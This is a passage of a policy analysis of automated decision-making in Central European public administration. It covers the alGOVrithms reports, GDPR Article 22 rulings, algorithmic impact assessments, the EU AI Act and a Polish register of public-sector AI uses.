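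The 2019 alGOVrithms report says that the EU rule on automated decisions "seems" not to matter in most of its cases, because there was a "human factor" or the algorithm did not directly affect citizens. It gives the Prague police review as an example. The human factor in Prague and in STIR does not settle whether the rule applied, because EU data protection authorities had already stated in guidelines in February 2018 that a token human gesture was not enough. The person had to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

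By that standard, the Polish job centres were a doubtful case. Staff changed fewer than 1 per cent of the program's classifications, so the program in effect decided what help most people could get. The low rate does not prove that staff failed to think about each case, since the program might usually have been right. The government scrapped the system in December 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should define the data the system used.

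Hungarian law also allowed fully automated decisions in simple administrative cases. Article 22 is clearly relevant to these decisions, even if they fall under the exception for processing authorised by law.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed the "human factor" argument further in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise both companies might avoid having to explain the result, since SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

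STIR has a similar structure, in which the clearing house produces a score and the revenue administration acts on it. But officials block so few of the businesses the system flags that it would be hard to argue that the score alone determines the outcome. The researchers' reading may therefore hold for account blocks, but it looks weaker for decisions about opening accounts. The amending bill lets a bank see the indicator when a business opens its first account there, and a bank that refused a sole trader mainly because of the indicator would be acting much like the bank in the SCHUFA case. A limited company could not rely on this argument, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

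The judgment is harder to apply to Prague's speed cameras. The officer relies completely on the measured speed, but that speed is a record of what a car did, not a prediction of a person's behaviour like SCHUFA's score. Speeding fines may also fall under a separate EU directive on policing and criminal offences, which has its own rule on automated decisions. Article 22 seems more likely to apply to Wrocław's kindergarten admissions. A kindergarten place matters a great deal to a family, and the admissions committee added little to the decision if it simply approved the list that the software produced.

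Whether Article 22 applies also affects what people can find out. In February 2025 the court ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two interests.

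For decisions under Article 22, an authority can therefore no longer refuse access to information merely by saying that a supplier owns the code, as authorities often did in 2019. STIR is different because the GDPR allows governments to restrict the right of access by law to protect tax collection and criminal investigations. But the court's procedure would suit STIR well. A judge could examine the indicator and the reasons for it without showing the thresholds to the account holder, who would at least know that someone outside the tax administration had checked them.

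## The safeguards that were missing, the recommendations and their reception

A court can examine a disputed decision only after someone complains, and the person affected may not know that software was involved. Other safeguards apply earlier, such as tests before launch, a list of the systems in use and regular audits. The 2019 alGOVrithms report found almost none of these in the six countries.

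### The gaps and the proposed remedies

Škop and the other authors found no government with a general policy on automated decision-making, and no law that fully set out the rights and duties of citizens and the state. In Poland, neither the Ministry of Digital Affairs nor the prime minister's office was working on the subject. AlgorithmWatch noted that the ministry's AI action plan did not cover the use or regulation of automated decisions in public administration. In Georgia, every public body could develop whatever software it needed, and no institution was responsible for policy on it. The researchers reported the same in the other five countries.

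The officials who worked with the programs often understood them little better than the public did. Škop and the other authors cited officials who allocated nursery places or preselected bidders as examples. When an authority did explain a program, it used very complicated language and left crucial questions unanswered. It was also unclear who was responsible for a program's accuracy, since the state owned some programs and outside companies owned others.

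Izdebski's policy recommendations match these gaps roughly as follows.

| What the researchers found | What they recommended |
|---|---|
| No general policy and no ethical standards | A government policy with ethical guidelines |
| No comprehensive law | A clear legal framework |
| No body that knew which systems existed | A coordination body within the government |
| No independent audits, except of Serbia's court system | Compulsory audits by external, independent bodies |
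| No study of needs or effects before launch | Algorithmic Impact Assessments |
| Code withheld on grounds of copyright, security or economic secrecy | Transparency clauses in suppliers' contracts and open access to source code |
| Officials who did not understand the tools | Guidelines explaining how the algorithms work |
| Unclear responsibility for errors | A system of review and remedy |

The recommendations also called for civil society groups and outside experts to take part from the start. Izdebski argued in the Apolitical article that human rights organisations could contribute their knowledge of discrimination and the "civic tech" community could help governments build tools that serve citizens.

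The coordination body is probably the most urgent item on the list, because a government cannot audit or assess programs it does not know it has.

Hungary came closest to having a legal framework for government algorithms. As Škop and colleagues explained in the 2023 edition, Hungarian law allows a fully automated decision only on four conditions: a law or decree permits it, the authority already has all the data or can get them automatically, the decision requires no deliberation, and there is no opposing party. These limits are sensible for issuing a parking permit, but they do not apply to software that prepares a decision for a person to make.

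The Hungarian police used that distinction when researchers for the 2021 edition asked about their traffic cameras. According to Škop and colleagues, the police replied that their system fell outside the research because automation merely supported it. Yet data from 525 cameras passed through the system and became case files before anyone could intervene. If a law covered only full automation, other authorities could give the same answer.

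### What an impact assessment would contain

An Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a study that an authority carries out before it introduces a system. Izdebski compared it to the regulatory impact assessments that governments prepare for new laws. The authority would have to show that it needs the system, describe the effect on citizens' rights, define the risks and explain how it will evaluate the results.

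In February 2023 the Moje Państwo Foundation, as ePaństwo was by then called, published a form for such assessments. Siwanowicz-Suska, Kajalidis and Paszcza (2023), in *Ocena wpływu algorytmów systemów sztucznej inteligencji i systemów automatycznego podejmowania decyzji*, modelled it on Dutch and Canadian versions. Canada has required public bodies to make and publish these assessments since 2019. Officials using the Polish form would have to set out:

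1. the legal basis, the problem they want to solve, and whether they have tried to solve it without automation;
2. how the system works, how they will measure its results, and whether anyone has audited a similar one elsewhere;
3. whether its decisions are hard to explain, whether their effects are reversible and how long they last;
4. the risks to rights, health, economic interests and the environment, with the groups affected, the precautions taken and a plan in case something goes wrong;
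5. who is responsible for the system and for each decision, whether a supervising official is competent to challenge it, and how a citizen can appeal;
6. which personal data it uses, whom they consulted and who will build it.

Such a form would have required officials in Wrocław to state whether they could give reasons for a kindergarten admissions result and how they would communicate with families if something went wrong. The officials whom parents later questioned could not explain the results, so an honest answer about reasons might have revealed that problem in advance. The form would not have found the malfunction that sent children to the wrong preschools. Tests might have, and the foundation's proposal requires documented tests before launch.

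Two questions on the form require officials to decide whether the system's goals are important enough to justify the risks, and whether any risk is unacceptable enough to abandon the project. Siwanowicz-Suska and colleagues set no threshold, and the officials who answer will often be the ones who want the system. Ideally, the foundation's authors would have an independent public institution do the assessment, but Poland had no specialised body that could do it.

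Two abandoned systems suggest where the threshold should be. In 2018 the London borough of Hackney used software to identify families that might need help from social workers. It did not inform the families whose data it used, and the private supplier kept the risk indicators secret as commercially sensitive. The Dutch government's SyRI system looked for welfare fraud and only made recommendations to officials, but the people it flagged could not see their own data. In early 2020 a Dutch court found that SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government withdrew it.

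Both authorities could have recognised these faults from the plans. An authority should stop a project if it has no legal basis, or if the authority could not explain the grounds for a decision to the person affected, or at least to a court. It should also stop if an error could do serious, irreversible harm, unless it can change the design to prevent this.

*AlgoPolska* (Mileszyk and colleagues, 2019) made the stricter proposal that the law should name areas in which only people may make decisions. The office that wants the software would then have no say in whether it could make decisions in those areas. But parliament would have to foresee the dangerous uses, and a broad ban might also rule out harmless tools.

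### Simple tools, security and suppliers' rights

The strongest practical objection to compulsory assessments is that they are too burdensome for most of the programs in the survey, which were simple. Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, concluded from the case of the Polish job centres that assessing even a simple system takes a lot of time and resources. A small town that had to complete the whole form for every minor program would probably do so carelessly.

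Siwanowicz-Suska and colleagues try to avoid this by adjusting the duties to three levels of impact. Their level 1 example is a program that assigns residents' requests to officials based on arrival time and each official's caseload. Answers to common questions and information about appeals are enough for such a system. Level 2 includes speed cameras that issue fines automatically. A driver can get a fine reversed, but an undetected error could affect many people, so the authority must explain individual decisions on request.

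Level 3 includes software that interprets medical images, where a mistake may be irreversible. At this level, the authority must explain every decision that refuses a service or restricts a right, and a person must make the final decision. An official ranked at least under-secretary of state or deputy mayor must approve the system.

The level 1 example works much like the Polish draw of judges. A resident loses little if one clerk answers a letter instead of another, but the choice of judge can affect a verdict. Algorithms should therefore get more scrutiny when more is at stake for citizens.

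Security is a reasonable exception to openness, but authorities can apply it too broadly. In the 2023 edition, Škop and colleagues wanted Polish law to require publication of algorithms and source code except in strictly defined cases, such as security or narrowly defined business confidentiality. They also described a system at Prague airport that scans everyone's face and compares it with a police database of wanted people. The agencies that run it are secretive about the details.

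As with STIR, some of this secrecy is justified, but publishing how often the system mistakes an innocent traveller for someone else would hardly help a fugitive. An external auditor could also examine the parts that must stay secret, so the compulsory audits demanded in 2019 would address security objections better than open code.

As with the Slovak Judiciary Council's tool, an authority needs to secure access to the code in the contract, because afterwards it depends on the supplier's goodwill. Škop and colleagues give the example of a Hungarian surveillance database whose buyers did not purchase the source code in 2015, so only one company could develop it further.

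Publishing the code is harder when the software is a ready-made product. Public bodies in Hungary have bought the kind of fraud-detection software that banks use, and a company with many such customers is unlikely to publish its code for one of them. In the 2021 edition, Škop and colleagues proposed a more realistic minimum for these cases. Tender notices would state the tool's purpose and the data it will process, and would limit trade secrecy enough for the authority to explain fully how the tool affects citizens' rights and obligations.

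### The reception in Poland

Mileszyk and Tarkowski discussed the report in their 2020 chapter on Poland. They noted that the researchers had interviewed experts and decision-makers as well as sending information requests, and concluded that the region had a long way to go. They also wrote that the researchers had "proved" that access to algorithms and code was not possible. This is too strong, since the researchers had found exceptions in Czech law.

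A fairly small circle of people took up the subject in Poland. Tarkowski was president of Centrum Cyfrowe, a think tank that was also calling for rules on automated decisions. Paszcza, who co-wrote *AlgoPolska*, later helped design the foundation's assessment form. According to Mileszyk and Tarkowski, non-profit organisations had brought automated decision-making into the Polish debate in 2019, but the government gave it limited recognition.

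None of the six governments appears to have published a reply to the 2019 recommendations. The closest thing to an official response is Poland's AI policy, which the government adopted around the end of 2020 after a consultation that included ePaństwo. In the 2021 edition, Škop and colleagues wrote that the government had taken up some remarks from the 2019 report or, "more realistically", had committed to carrying out some of the recommendations.

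These commitments included a compulsory self-assessment before launch and a model for explaining and appealing AI-assisted decisions, both due by the end of 2023. The government also promised to involve civil society. The authors found signs of discussion about transparency clauses and open source code, but no clear promise.

This does not prove that the report influenced the policy. The account comes from the report's own authors, and the government could have found similar ideas elsewhere. Škop and colleagues mention the European Commission's commitment to impact assessments in its white paper on AI. The Polish policy also covered only AI, so it would have left out most of the programs in the 2019 survey.

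In March 2023, with nine months still to go, Škop and colleagues reported that the government had either not started these tasks or would finish them late. Its answers to information requests showed that the digital minister, who was responsible for coordinating digitalisation, had no list, "even in working form", of programs that supported decisions in public bodies, and did not know whether anyone recorded the errors or rights violations they caused. The Ministry of Justice kept no such records for courts or prosecutors. Izdebski and the other authors had called for a coordination body four years earlier.

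### How the advice changed

The coordination body that alGOVrithms proposed in 2019 could have been a unit in an existing ministry. In 2021 Škop and colleagues asked for a new regulatory body that would monitor and audit systems and report annually on their use and possible abuse. They also wanted a permanent group of outside experts to advise the government, and at least two trained people in every institution that uses information technology. The regulator would still have been part of the government, so it might not have been independent of the offices it audited.

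A scandal in the Netherlands may have contributed to this stronger demand. Škop and colleagues wrote that Dutch authorities had wrongly targeted more than 26,000 families over childcare benefits and made many repay thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, two months before the second edition appeared.

The eight recommendations of 2021 did not include impact assessments. These returned in 2023, when Škop and colleagues called for Poland to make them compulsory, particularly for systems used by courts and prosecutors. They now gave each country its own advice, calling for an independent body with the power to audit systems in Czechia and a public database of automated decision-making in Hungary. They also wanted Polish authorities to publish their plans well before building or buying a system.

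The 2023 edition also divided transparency into levels. An office would first explain on its website who made the system, who is responsible for it, which data it uses and how to complain. It would then publish the algorithm and the code. Such an explanation is more useful to most citizens than open code alone. Any parent in Wrocław could have used the name of someone responsible for correcting errors, including the many who could not have found an error in the code.

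By this time the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, and Škop and colleagues wrote that governments seemed to be waiting for it while neglecting simpler tools. The Polish digital minister confirmed that no work on national rules would begin until the EU had agreed on the text. The Act would apply only to AI, so waiting for it was a poor reason to postpone everything.

In Hungary, the government promised an ethics body in its 2020 AI strategy, but in 2023 the researchers found no news of the body's rules. In August 2022 the government moved responsibility for its IT to a new state-owned company, which made outside scrutiny harder. Hungary has a catalogue of the state's software, but with a few exceptions only public bodies can use it. The government so already has much of the overview that the researchers were looking for in 2019, and could let the public see it.

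### The AI Act and a Polish register

Siwanowicz-Suska and colleagues pointed out a gap in the draft AI Act that mattered particularly to public bodies. Only the provider of a high-risk system had to assess whether it met the Act's requirements. A public body that developed its own AI for deciding on benefits would have to make the assessment, but one that bought the system could rely on the manufacturer, which would know much less about how officials were going to use it.

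The EU largely closed this gap in the final Act, which it adopted in 2024. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk AI. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as benefits and courts until December 2027 at the latest. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so the draw of judges would probably remain outside it.

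In Poland, the non-governmental organisation Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska has built the kind of register that the government lacked in 2023. Its *Wiemy, jak stworzyć publiczny rejestr AI. Teraz czas na działanie państwa* (7 December 2026) presents the register as a working model for an official one. Users can look up which institution uses a tool, what for, who supplied it, and what the institution has disclosed about the tool's cost and risks. The register contains examples from research covering 2025, and Watchdog Polska does not claim that it is complete or up to date.

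The organisation had sent information requests to 5,480 institutions in the summer of 2025. Of the 74 per cent that answered, 9 per cent, or roughly 365 institutions, said they used AI. The real number is probably higher, because some institutions did not consider their tools AI even when the tools could classify cases or support decisions.

In July 2026 Watchdog Polska sent three demands to the Sejm's digital affairs committee. The group wants an official register of AI uses in procedures that lead to administrative decisions, a notice on every document in a case where an office used AI, and a ban on undisclosed use. The register would list uses as well as products, because the same program might summarise letters in one office and choose whom to inspect in another. The notice would direct people to the relevant entry, which they might not otherwise think to look for.

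The ban would need some consequence for offices that break it. Criminal penalties for officials would be harsh because many do not understand the tools they use, and might make offices even less willing to answer questions. It would help citizens more to have the decision reconsidered without the undisclosed system.

All three demands depend on an office recognising that it uses AI. A register of automated decision-making would avoid much of this problem and would also include the program that assigns judges.
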